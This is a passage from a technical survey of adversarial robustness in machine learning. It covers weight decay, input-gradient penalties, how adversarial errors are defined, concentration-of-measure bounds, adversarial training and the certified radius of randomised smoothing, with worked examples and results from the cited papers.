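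They also compared the small network with a much larger one that had undergone adversarial training. The larger network was more accurate under PGD up to about 40 steps. But when 26% of the pixel values were randomly swapped, the small network with weight decay classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the larger one. The two networks differ greatly in size and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay. The difference of a few percentage points that weight decay made within the same network is a better estimate of its effect. Neither test used an L2 budget.

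### Why weight norms say little about a deep network

A model's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest upper bound on how much its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. For a linear model, $L$ equals $\|w\|_2$. For a network, the weights give only an upper bound on $L$. Szegedy and colleagues compute such a bound by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with eight layers of weights, these factors range from 2.75 to 11.

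Their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation layers. If the correct class led by 10 points, this bound would guarantee the prediction only for perturbations shorter than about 0.00001. The product is so large because it is calculated as if each layer stretched its input in the worst possible direction and these directions lined up from one layer to the next. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out. They propose penalising each layer's stretching factor directly.

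Weight decay controls these factors even more loosely, because it penalises the sum of a layer's squared weights. If two layers each have 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and the same sum, one that stretches only a single direction has a stretching factor 64 times as large as one that stretches all directions equally.

Rescaling the weights can also lower a network's Lipschitz constant without making it more robust. In a ReLU network without intercepts or normalisation, multiplying all the weights by 0.9 multiplies the class scores by 0.9 once for every layer. With eight layers, the scores and the Lipschitz constant both fall to 43% of their original values. Galloway and colleagues note that neither the predictions nor the vulnerability to perturbations changes. As in the linear case, smaller weights help only if they lead training to a different boundary.

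### Penalising the slope at the data

A more direct approach penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, minimise the expected value of

$$\text{loss}(f(x), y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\bigl\|\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(f(x), y)\bigr\|_*^2$$

The penalty $\lambda\|g\|_*^2/2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, can be derived from an attacker who may choose a perturbation $\delta$ of any size, but whose gain is the increase in loss minus $\|\delta\|^2/(2a)$. A larger $a$ means less is subtracted for a perturbation of a given length. If the loss is linear in the input, the attacker's largest gain is $a\|g\|_*^2/2$, which equals the penalty when $\lambda = a$. Where the loss curves upwards, $\lambda$ has to be larger than $a$ to cover the attacker's gain.

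With a fixed budget, the same straight-line approximation gives a penalty of $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\,\text{loss}\|_*$. For linear regression the gradient has length $2|r|\,\|w\|_2$, so the penalty equals the middle term of the worst-case loss, and the approximation omits $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$. In the example with residual 0.5, it gives a loss of 0.55 instead of 0.64. For a network, the omitted terms can be much larger.

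A small gradient at the training inputs is not enough to protect a model, because the loss can still rise steeply a short distance away, as it does when the model rounds pixel values. Finlay and Oberman guard against this by estimating the slope using the loss at a second point, a short step away in the gradient's direction. This also discourages some curvature and makes training faster. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and recorded the nearest error any method found for each image.

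| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Average L2 distance to an error | Average distance by Lipschitz estimate | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 0.12 | 0.006 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, up to 2 steps per value | 6.2% | 0.66 | 0.05 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, up to 8 steps per value | 16.3% | 0.74 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 8.0% | 0.63 | 0.14 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 20.3% | 0.81 | 0.30 | 5.1 |

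The gradient penalty increased the distance at least fivefold. The stronger version had the largest distance in the table, but also the highest clean error. At nearly equal distances, 0.63 and 0.66, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, even though it was trained against L∞ attacks and this test used L2 attacks. The gradient penalty's clearest advantage is that training took about half as long.

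On ImageNet, the stronger penalty raised the average distance from 0.55 to 1.75. The share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses rose from 6.9% to 10.3%. Finlay and Oberman did not adversarially train an ImageNet network for comparison because it would have taken too long.

The Lipschitz estimates are below the distances at which attacks succeeded, by a factor of 20 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and by factors of 4.5 and 2.7 for the penalised networks. The smaller gap for the penalised networks suggests that the penalty makes the slope more uniform as well as smaller. The estimates come from the largest gradients in a sample of inputs, so they are not proofs either.

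### The cost of fitting noisy labels exactly

A penalty can also help by preventing an exact fit to noisy labels. In regression without an attacker, some methods fit every training label exactly and still learn at the best possible rate, because their predictions return to a smooth curve within a very short distance of each training point. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that these methods no longer learn at the best possible rate when an attacker can move the input.

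The analysis assumes that the true function is smooth, that the $n$ training inputs are spread fairly evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube, and that the labels contain normal noise. An attacker moves a new input by at most $r$, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction at the moved input and the true value at the original one. If a training input is within reach, the attacker can move there, where the prediction of a model that fits the training data exactly includes that label's noise. The number of training inputs within reach is of order $nr^d$. While this number is small, exact fitting adds a term of the same order to the best achievable worst-case risk. Once it is around 1 or more, the risk of an exact fit no longer goes to zero as $n$ grows.

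More data can then make matters worse, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. With one input variable spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a reach of 0.0001, a typical new input has on average 0.2 training inputs within reach if there are 1,000, and 20 if there are 100,000. The attacker can choose the one with the largest noise, and the largest of 20 noise values is usually larger than a single one. Fitting the labels slightly less closely doesn't solve the problem. In general, a model can avoid the extra error only if it is free to miss labels by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is how the largest noise value among $n$ examples grows.

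Simulations show that two methods can have the same clean error but differ in their vulnerability to attack. Peng and Yang estimated a cubic curve from 80 noisy points with a smooth local method, and with a version of it altered only at the training points to pass close to every label. Both had a median squared error of 0.072 without an attack. When the attacker could move inputs by 0.05 on an interval of length 4, the error was 0.158 for the smooth method and 0.489 for the altered version.

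Below the threshold, adversarial training is equivalent to finding the minimum-norm exact fit. This fit minimises the worst-case loss on the training set, but that loss is measured against noisy labels, so the fit can still do badly on new inputs under attack.

Peng and Yang argue that exact fitting may be a key reason why deep networks lack robustness. Their theorem applies to networks of any design that fit noisy labels almost exactly, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how many numbers make up each input. If photographs of 3,072 numbers were spread evenly over the cube, the chance of finding any of 50,000 training images within a distance of 0.5 would be below $10^{-4000}$. The extra term would be negligible at that budget, so the theorem does not explain why networks misclassify photographs after such small changes. Real photographs are closer together because they are concentrated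 in a small part of the cube, but this violates the theorem's assumption that inputs are evenly spread.

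## Which changed predictions are errors, and whether they can be avoided

Peng and Yang compare the prediction at a moved input with the true value at the original one. The robust risk does the same for classification, comparing the prediction at $x+\delta$ with the label of $x$. This works as long as the perturbation is too small to change the correct answer. If the correct answer does change, a model may have to change its prediction to be right.

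### Three ways to count errors

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of an error at a perturbed input $x'$. Suppose an attacker changes an image of a 7 so much that people read it as a 3. Two models classify the original as a 7, but after the change one outputs 3 and the other still outputs 7.

| Definition | The prediction at $x'$ is an error if it differs from | Model that answers 3 | Model that still answers 7 |
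|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | the true class of $x$ | error | correct |
| Prediction change | the model's own prediction at $x$ | error | correct |
| Error region | the true class of $x'$ | correct | error |

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) reproduces examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 whose true class changed after an attack. Some of the perturbations were limited to an L2 length of 6, twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

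All three definitions agree if the model classifies the original input correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the true class. If the true class stays fixed but the model may misclassify the original input, the original-label and error-region definitions still agree, but the prediction-change definition ignores mistakes the model made before the attack. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition in general, because only it guarantees that the model misclassifies the perturbed input.

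Whether a changed prediction is an error depends on whether the correct label has changed too. When a spammer replaces suspicious words with harmless ones, the message is still spam, so the filter should still label it as spam. But if a patient's measurements change because the patient has recovered, a diagnostic model should change its prediction.

### The two-feature example again

In the two-feature example, the label is partly random even when we know the input, so we take an input's true class to be the more probable one. The unpenalised model always picks this class, and a classifier that does so is called Bayes optimal. The table gives the share of inputs for which no perturbation of length up to 0.2 produces an error.

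| An error is a prediction that differs from | Unpenalised model | Model with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| the original label | 9.0% | 79.3% |
| the model's own prediction at the original input | 9.0% | 90.3% |
| the more probable class at the perturbed input | 100% | about 9% |

The ranking is reversed in the last row. The attack on the second feature makes the other class far more probable for a typical input, and the unpenalised model switches to that class. The penalised model hardly uses the second feature, so it keeps its prediction, which is a mistake under the error-region definition.

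The penalised model scores higher in the second row than in the first because about 11% of inputs start out misclassified and stay that way under every allowed perturbation. These inputs count as robust under the prediction-change definition.

If someone alters the record of the second feature but not the object it describes, the unpenalised model's changed predictions are errors, and 9.0% is the relevant figure. They are still the best possible predictions for unaltered inputs with the same values.

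### Errors relative to a reference classifier

Suggala and colleagues define errors relative to a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the model and the reference agree on the original input and the perturbation changes the model's prediction but not the reference's. Their adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists within the size limit.

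They then consider training that minimises the ordinary risk plus any multiple of this adversarial risk. If the reference is Bayes optimal, every solution is too, because the reference has the lowest possible ordinary risk and, by definition, an adversarial risk of zero. There is then no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The unpenalised two-feature model therefore also has an adversarial risk of zero.

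With the original-label definition, the same conclusion requires some Bayes optimal classifier to give a single class to the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around almost every input. Suggala and colleagues prove that without this margin condition, giving enough weight to the adversarial term leads to a classifier that is not Bayes optimal. The two-feature example is far from meeting the condition, since 91% of its inputs lie within 0.2 of the best boundary.

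They checked the condition on points spread evenly over two squares, separated by a gap that left a margin of 1 on either side of the best boundary. In each square, 70% of the labels belonged to one class, so no classifier could have an error rate below 30%. Linear classifiers trained against perturbations of up to 1 reached 30%. With larger perturbations, the error rate could rise if the adversarial term had a large weight.

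It is unclear whether photographs satisfy the condition. A user study that Suggala and colleagues cite suggests that CIFAR-10 fails it for changes of 0.1 to every colour value, but this is about three times the usual L∞ limit. They leave the question open for commonly used limits.

Even if a classifier can be both accurate and robust, ordinary training may not find one. One of their theorems concerns a classifier with the correct weights on the informative features and tiny weights on many irrelevant ones. Suppose all features have standard deviation 1, the class means are 6 apart, the weights on the informative features have an L2 norm of 3, and each of 10,000 irrelevant features has a weight of $\pm 0.01$. The classifier is 99.8% accurate, close to the maximum of 99.9%. Changing every irrelevant feature by 0.18 can make it misclassify nearly every input, though the true classes stay the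 same.

That perturbation, however, has an L2 length of 18, three times the distance between the class means. The theorem shows a weakness to L∞ attacks but doesn't explain why small L2 perturbations succeed. Another of their theorems, closer to the L2 case, shows that when the data leave some weights undetermined, gradient descent can end at a classifier that is Bayes optimal but fragile.

### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

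In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) make a similar distinction. They assume that the probability of each class depends on a true score $w_\star\cdot x$. An attack that changes the prediction of a learned classifier with weights $\hat w$ is consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged, and inconsistent otherwise.

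A consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to $w_\star$. Let $\hat w_\perp$ be the part of $\hat w$ that is perpendicular to $w_\star$. The perturbation then changes the learned score by $\hat w_\perp\cdot\delta$, which is at most $\varepsilon\|\hat w_\perp\|_2$ in size. A consistent L2 attack on $x$ therefore exists exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2 \;\ge\; |\hat w\cdot x|$$

For an unrestricted attack, the condition has $\|\hat w\|_2$ on the left instead. If $\theta$ is the angle between the learned and true weights, the shortest consistent perturbation is $1/\sin\theta$ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. It is twice as long at 30°, and at 0° no consistent perturbation changes the prediction.

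The condition holds for any distribution of inputs, so we can apply it to the two-feature example, where $w_\star$ points in the direction of the unpenalised model's weights. No consistent attack on that model exists, because every perturbation that changes its prediction also changes the probability of the true class. The model with $\lambda = 1$ has weights 77° from the true direction, so a consistent attack with a budget of 0.2 can change its prediction on 9.4% of inputs, compared with 9.7% for an unrestricted attack. These figures leave out cases where the true class changes but the model's prediction does not, which dominate under the error-region definition.

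Consistent attacks keep the true score fixed, which is stricter than keeping the true class fixed. The error rate under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error rate under attacks that preserve the class, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

With many input variables, even well-aligned weights leave room for consistent attacks. For normally distributed inputs with the same variance in all $d$ directions and a typical length of 1, the share of inputs open to a consistent attack is

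$$2\,\Phi\bigl(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\sin\theta\bigr) - 1$$

When $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a twentieth of the typical input's length, and the cosine between the learned and true weights is 0.9, the share is 17% for 100 variables and 77% for 3,072. Raising the cosine to 0.99 reduces the share for 3,072 variables to 30%. Vilucchio and colleagues note that in the setting they analyse, no method can align the weights perfectly from a limited number of examples per variable, so some consistent attacks always remain.

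They recommend a penalty on the dual norm of the attack, because that norm limits the left side of the condition. An L2 penalty helps against L2 attacks only if it changes the direction of the weight vector, not just its length. They also find that, when variances are unequal, a misaligned classifier is more vulnerable if its error $\hat w_\perp$ lies in directions of low variance. This is consistent with the point about L2 penalties and with Tanay and Griffin's account of tilting.

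### Models with more parameters

The number of parameters also affects how well a model can match the true rule. Suggala and colleagues argue that if the margin condition holds, larger networks should become more robust even under ordinary training, because they can come closer to a Bayes optimal classifier. Their experiments with small perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed this pattern. Adversarially trained networks also became more accurate on clean inputs as they grew.

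Vilucchio and colleagues find a less regular effect in a model that they can solve exactly. A fixed number of hidden variables determines the label, and the classifier receives noisy features computed from them. Adding features gives the classifier more weights to fit. For each number of features, they choose the penalty and training budget that work best, and let the attacker perturb the hidden variables.

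Over the plotted range, using more features lowered the total error under consistent attacks, while the share of inputs that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it stayed about constant or rose slightly. Both trends eventually reverse as the number of features grows without limit, because the learned weights lose their alignment with the true rule. The model then gets fewer inputs right before the attack, so fewer correct predictions can become wrong.

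More data always helped, but the best number of features depended on the amount of data. A small two-layer network trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that these trends may explain why experiments on large networks have produced contradictory results, but their model leaves out feature learning, which is a large part of what deep networks do.

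### Why errors could be within reach of every input

Several theorems imply that, for some input distributions, a model's errors can't all lie far from ordinary inputs. They assume that the model makes some errors and that the inputs are spread out so that any set with noticeable probability lies close to almost all other inputs.

The clearest case is the normal distribution, through the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) credits to Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975). Let the inputs have standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, let $E$ be any set of inputs, and let $E_\varepsilon$ be the set of all points within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of $E$. Then

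$$P(E_\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(E)\bigr) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Bigr)$$

The two sides are equal when $E$ consists of everything beyond a flat boundary.

If errors have probability 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, so the right side reaches one half at $\varepsilon = 2.33\sigma$, as in the earlier example with 784 variables. At least 99% of inputs lie within $4.65\sigma$ of an error. Neither distance depends on the number of variables $d$, so both are small compared with a typical input's length, $\sigma\sqrt d$, when $d$ is large.

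The inequality says nothing about a model that makes no errors at all. For a model that makes some, reducing the error rate helps, though the distance grows slowly:

| Probability of an error | Half of inputs are at most this far from an error | Smallest possible share of inputs within $2\sigma$ of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.33\sigma$ | 37% |
| 0.01% | $3.72\sigma$ | 4.3% |
| 0.0001% | $4.75\sigma$ | 0.3% |

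Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance to the nearest error. It has a larger effect on the share of inputs within a fixed distance of an error, which falls from 37% to 0.3% in the best case.

The assumption of equal spread matters just as much. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extends the inequality to normal distributions whose spread differs between directions. For L2 distance, we can replace $\sigma$ with the largest standard deviation in any direction. If every number in a CIFAR-10-sized image varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, a model with a 1% error rate would have errors within 0.5 of at least 37% of images. Raising the standard deviation to 5 in one direction would lower the guaranteed share to 1.3%, because the errors could all lie at the far end of that direction,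 more than 0.5 away from nearly all images.

### Beyond the normal distribution

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that the argument works for any distribution with concentration of measure, not just the normal distribution. Concentration of measure means that if a set contains at least half of the probability, widening it by a small distance $b$ makes it cover nearly all of the probability.

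Suppose that "nearly everything" means more than 99%, and that the errors $E$ have a probability of 1%. Every input outside the widened set $E_b$ is more than $b$ away from $E$, so widening this outside set by $b$ includes none of $E$ and covers at most 99% of the probability. If the outside set contained more than half of the probability, widening it by $b$ would cover more than 99%, so it contains at most half. $E_b$ therefore contains at least half, and widening it by $b$ covers more than 99%. This means an attacker with a budget of $2b$ can move almost every input to an error.

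Spheres and cubes have this property, as do many distributions with independent components. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the distances for strings of random bits, measured in changed bits. With 10,000 bits and an initial error rate of 1%, changing about 117 bits is enough to raise the error rate to 50%, and changing about 234 is enough to raise it to 99%. Changing 117 bits moves a string an L2 distance of 10.8, while two random strings are typically 71 apart.

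Both papers use the error-region definition, so these attacks produce inputs that the model actually misclassifies. The weak premise is about the data, since Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds, like the others proved by then, don't cover distributions of images or voices.

The argument could possibly be extended to images with a generative model, which turns a vector of normally distributed numbers with standard deviation 1 into a picture. If moving this vector by a distance of 1 changes the picture by at most $L$, then for any classifier with a 1% error rate, half of the pictures lie within $2.33L$ of an error. Applying this to photographs would require a generative model that reproduces their distribution well and has a small $L$.

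### A bound based on density

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, start from different premises. Images with values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube with one dimension for each value. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, measured relative to the uniform distribution on the cube. The classifier may be anything that assigns this class to at most half of the cube's volume, which is true of every class except possibly one. For a random image of the class, the probability that it is misclassified or that the prediction changes somewhere within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

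$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The classifier assigns at least half of the cube's volume to other classes. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, at most $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ of the volume lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from the region assigned to those classes. Only images that far away are safe from perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$. Since the class's density is at most $U$, the probability that one of its images is safe is at most $U$ times this bound.

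Suppose two classes divide the cube into equal halves and fill them evenly, so $U = 2$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, at most 0.06% of the images in either class are safe, even for a classifier that makes no errors. Nearly every image is so close to the other class that a perturbation of length 1 can change its true class. Shafahi and colleagues use the original-label definition, which counts the classifier's correct new answer as a failure. Their theorem can thus apply where the one by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody doesn't, but its result may only mean that the classes are close together.

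The bound also weakens very quickly as classes become more compact. For example, each image might have 3,072 values, with one class spread evenly over 0 to 0.5 in every value and the other over 0.5 to 1. Each class then has a density of $U = 2^{3072}$, and the bound gives no guarantee for $\varepsilon$ below about 18.4. A classifier that uses only average brightness is very robust here, because a typical image has to move a distance of 13.9 to reach the decision boundary.

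Nobody knows $U$ for photographs. If photographs lie on a thin surface in the cube, their density is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Shafahi and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise to every pixel would make the density finite, though it could still be enormous. A classifier could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know" in most of the cube, but an attacker could then push images into that region instead.

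Shafahi and colleagues also proved that higher resolution does not in itself make classifiers less robust. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels doubles the image's L2 length, and it also doubles the length of the perturbations that the best possible classifier can withstand. Ordinarily trained networks did become more fragile on enlarged digits, but Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to training and not to a fundamental limit. With adversarial training, the perturbations needed to fool the networks roughly doubled in length each time the width and height doubled.

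In another comparison, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the digits to 3,136 pixels, close to the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Networks for CIFAR-10 were still far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They think photographs are fundamentally harder because they are more varied and so less compact than digits. The experiment fits this explanation but can't establish it, since training may also work less well on photographs. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

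### How concentrated real images are

Whether such theorems explain the failures of trained models depends on how concentrated real images are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates this by searching for a set of images that contains at least a given share of the data and grows as little as possible when every point within $\varepsilon$ of it is added. The set represents a model's errors. If the enlarged set still contains only a small share of the data, a model with that error rate need not have errors near most inputs.

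For L2 distance, they built the set out of balls centred on training images. They added one ball at a time, each time choosing the ball that enlarged the widened set least, and measured the result on test images. For comparison, they used the method of Gilmer and colleagues, in which the set is everything beyond a flat boundary.

| Data and L2 distance | Flat boundary: share before and after widening | Balls: share before and after widening |
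|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 1.18% → 3.92% | 1.07% → 2.19% |
| MNIST, 3.16 | 1.18% → 9.73% | 1.02% → 4.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 5.27% → 5.58% | 5.16% → 5.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.49 | 5.27% → 5.93% | 5.14% → 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.98 | 5.27% → 6.47% | 5.12% → 6.56% |

On MNIST, a set containing about 1% of the test images grows to only 2.2% when expanded to include all images within an L2 distance of 1.58. The most L2-robust network that Mahloujifar and colleagues found in the literature also had a clean error of 1%, but attacks of length 1.5 raised its error to 20%, so concentration can't account for most of that increase. On CIFAR-10, expanding a set by a distance of about 0.5 adds less than one percentage point to its share of the test images.

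By the Gaussian inequality, a normal distribution would need a standard deviation of about 5.6 in every direction for a set with a flat boundary to grow as slowly as the best MNIST set does at an L2 distance of 1.58, and nearly 8 to match the best CIFAR-10 set at 0.49. Images are therefore far less concentrated in L2 distance than independent normal pixel values with standard deviations well below 1.

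The results are weaker under L∞ attacks. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the best set grew from 1.35% to 8.28%. An adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.20% on clean inputs and 10.70% under attack, so it may be close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the set grew from 14.22% to 29.21%, while the network's error rate rose from 12.70% to 52.96%. The search may have missed better sets, so the true limits could be lower.

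Mahloujifar and colleagues emphasise that they found a set of images, not a classifier. A model whose errors matched the best set would have to be right at every other point that a small perturbation of the data could reach, and they don't show that any training method could find such a model. Their measurements don't exclude other obstacles, such as a shortage of training data, but they rule out the claim that a 1% error rate by itself makes widespread vulnerability to small L2 perturbations unavoidable on these data sets.

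### Networks with random weights

Another group of theorems makes almost no assumptions about the data and looks at networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. A linear model shows what to expect. If $w$ points in a random direction, the score $w\cdot x$ typically has size $\|w\|_2\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, so by the distance formula the decision boundary is typically about

$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt d}$$

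away from $x$. This is the root-mean-square of the input's values. For a photograph with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, the distance is about 0.5 at any resolution, while the length of the image itself grows with the number of pixels.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the distance scales in the same way for deep random networks with extremely wide hidden layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* describes a parallel series of results. A 2020 theorem covered fully connected networks whose layers become narrower with depth, and other researchers had removed the width restriction by 2023. A 2025 result covered convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and are standard for photographs, but the distance it established was longer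 than necessary and the proof gave no way to find the perturbation.

The 2026 theorem in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* improves on both points. With probability at least 95% over the random weights, a single gradient step changes the predicted class. If most of the input's values aren't close to zero, this step has length of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, and essentially no shorter perturbation could change the class in general.

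The proof first shows that the network's score at the input is probably no larger than some constant $a$, and that the gradient there has length at least $C$. It then shows that the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient downhill over this distance therefore lowers the score at a rate of at least $2C/3$, for a total of at least $4a/3$. This is more than $a$, so a positive score becomes negative. A further argument replaces the continuous path with one step.

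The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths change, and a smooth activation function (the non-linear function that each layer applies to its outputs). The last requirement excludes ReLU, one of the most common choices, although the paper conjectures that a similar proof would work for it.

Random weights could be a poor guide to trained ones. A random network hasn't learned any classes, so its "adversarial examples" are changed predictions, not errors. Its score is also small compared with its gradient because its weights have no relation to the input, and training gives them one. For example, the support vector machine for half-white images had 10,000 inputs, and $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ was below 1, but its decision boundary was 35 away.

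However, weights that the data leave undetermined may stay close to their random starting values. De Palma and colleagues also report that experiments on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support their theory. Even if the theory is right about how distance scales with $d$, distances can vary widely at any given $d$, as they did among Finlay and Oberman's differently trained CIFAR-10 networks.

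## Minimising worst-case loss instead of average loss

Attacks on Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks needed perturbations more than five times as long, on average, as attacks on their ordinary one. Adversarial training changes the objective itself. It replaces the loss on each training example with the largest loss within the budget, and it can keep the penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}(f(x_i+\delta_i), y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

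At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is regularised ERM. For larger $\varepsilon$, evaluating the objective requires searching for the worst perturbation of each example, so training alternates between perturbing the examples and updating the weights.

### One round of training

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search the ball around each input for the perturbation with the highest loss, usually with PGD.
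3. Keep these perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the perturbed inputs.
4. Update the weights with this gradient and the gradient of the penalty.
5. Discard the perturbations, because the new weights have different weak points.

The third step treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when a single perturbation gives the highest loss, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. For a network, the search may miss the true maximum, and then the update only lowers the loss at the points the attack found.

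In linear regression we can find the worst perturbation exactly. Take weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, an input $(1, 1)$ with label 1, and a budget of 0.1. The prediction is 1.4, which is too high, so the worst perturbation moves the input in the direction of the weights, to $(1.06, 1.08)$. The prediction rises to 1.5 and the squared error from 0.16 to 0.25. The gradient at the perturbed input is also $(1.06, 1.08)$, compared with $(0.8, 0.8)$ at the original. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.01$ changes the weights to $(0.493, 0.690)$, and the worst squared error within the budget falls to 0.07.

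Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses this procedure for linear models with normally distributed inputs, and keeps the squared L2 penalty in the objective. In ordinary least squares without label noise, the true weights fit every example exactly, so each example's gradient is zero there and SGD can converge at a fixed learning rate. Under attack, an example that the model fits exactly still has a worst-case loss of $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, and its gradient is not zero. Sabelli proves that no fixed learning rate then guarantees steady progress towards the best weights. When training does converge, it reaches a ridge solution whose penalty strength is determined by the training itself.

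For deep networks, the main practical drawback is cost. If the search takes ten steps, each update needs eleven gradient computations instead of one.

### What the new guarantee covers

With the 0–1 loss, the worst loss within the budget is either 0 or 1 and depends only on the model and the example. The proofs for average loss therefore apply to the worst-case loss unchanged. For a million models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the robust risk exceeds the average worst-case training loss by at most about 3 percentage points, the same bound as before.

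Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, note that most work on how robust risk generalises uses Rademacher complexity. For linear models and L2 attacks, this complexity hardly grows. The attacker lowers the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and following the coin tosses with this extra term adds at most $\varepsilon B/(2\sqrt n)$, so

$$\text{Rad} \le \frac{B\,(r + \varepsilon/2)}{\sqrt n}$$

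For $B = r = 1$, 10,000 examples and a budget of 0.1, the complexity term in the bound rises from 2 points to 2.1.

As in the original guarantee, the unmodified inputs must be independent draws from $P$ and the class of models must be limited. The new condition is that the attacker stays within the budget and norm used in training. In the two-feature example, the linear classifier with the lowest robust risk at a budget of 0.2 has a robust accuracy of 79.6% at that budget, 68.5% at a budget of 0.5, and 46% at a budget of 1.

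Adversarial training can lower accuracy under some ordinary corruptions, as Ford and colleagues found for changes of contrast. In *RobustBench*, a normally trained network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained against L∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

The bound also requires the true worst-case loss on the training set. An attack can underestimate this loss, so for a network one needs a certificate, which is a proven upper bound on the loss.

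### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate by turning any base classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To classify an input $x$, $g$ repeatedly adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its values and returns the class that $f$ outputs most often. *RobustBench* ranks only deterministic models, because randomness often just makes gradient-based attacks harder, but it mentions a 2019 method by Cohen and colleagues as having provable guarantees.

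Suppose $f$ chooses class A on a noisy copy of $x$ with probability $p > 1/2$. Let $E$ be the set of inputs on which $f$ chooses another class, so that a noisy copy of $x$ falls in $E$ with probability $1-p$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input moves the centre of the noise to $x+\delta$. We know nothing about the shape of $E$, so we have to assume the shape whose probability increases most under this move.

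At a point $z$, the density of the moved noise divided by the density of the original noise is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $E$ therefore contains the points farthest in that direction, which means everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. (This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.) For $E$ to have probability $1-p$ under the original noise, the boundary must be at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the move, the probability of $E$ is at most

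$$\Phi\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} - \Phi^{-1}(p)\right)$$

Class A keeps its majority as long as this is below one half. The prediction of $g$ is therefore certain not to change within the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

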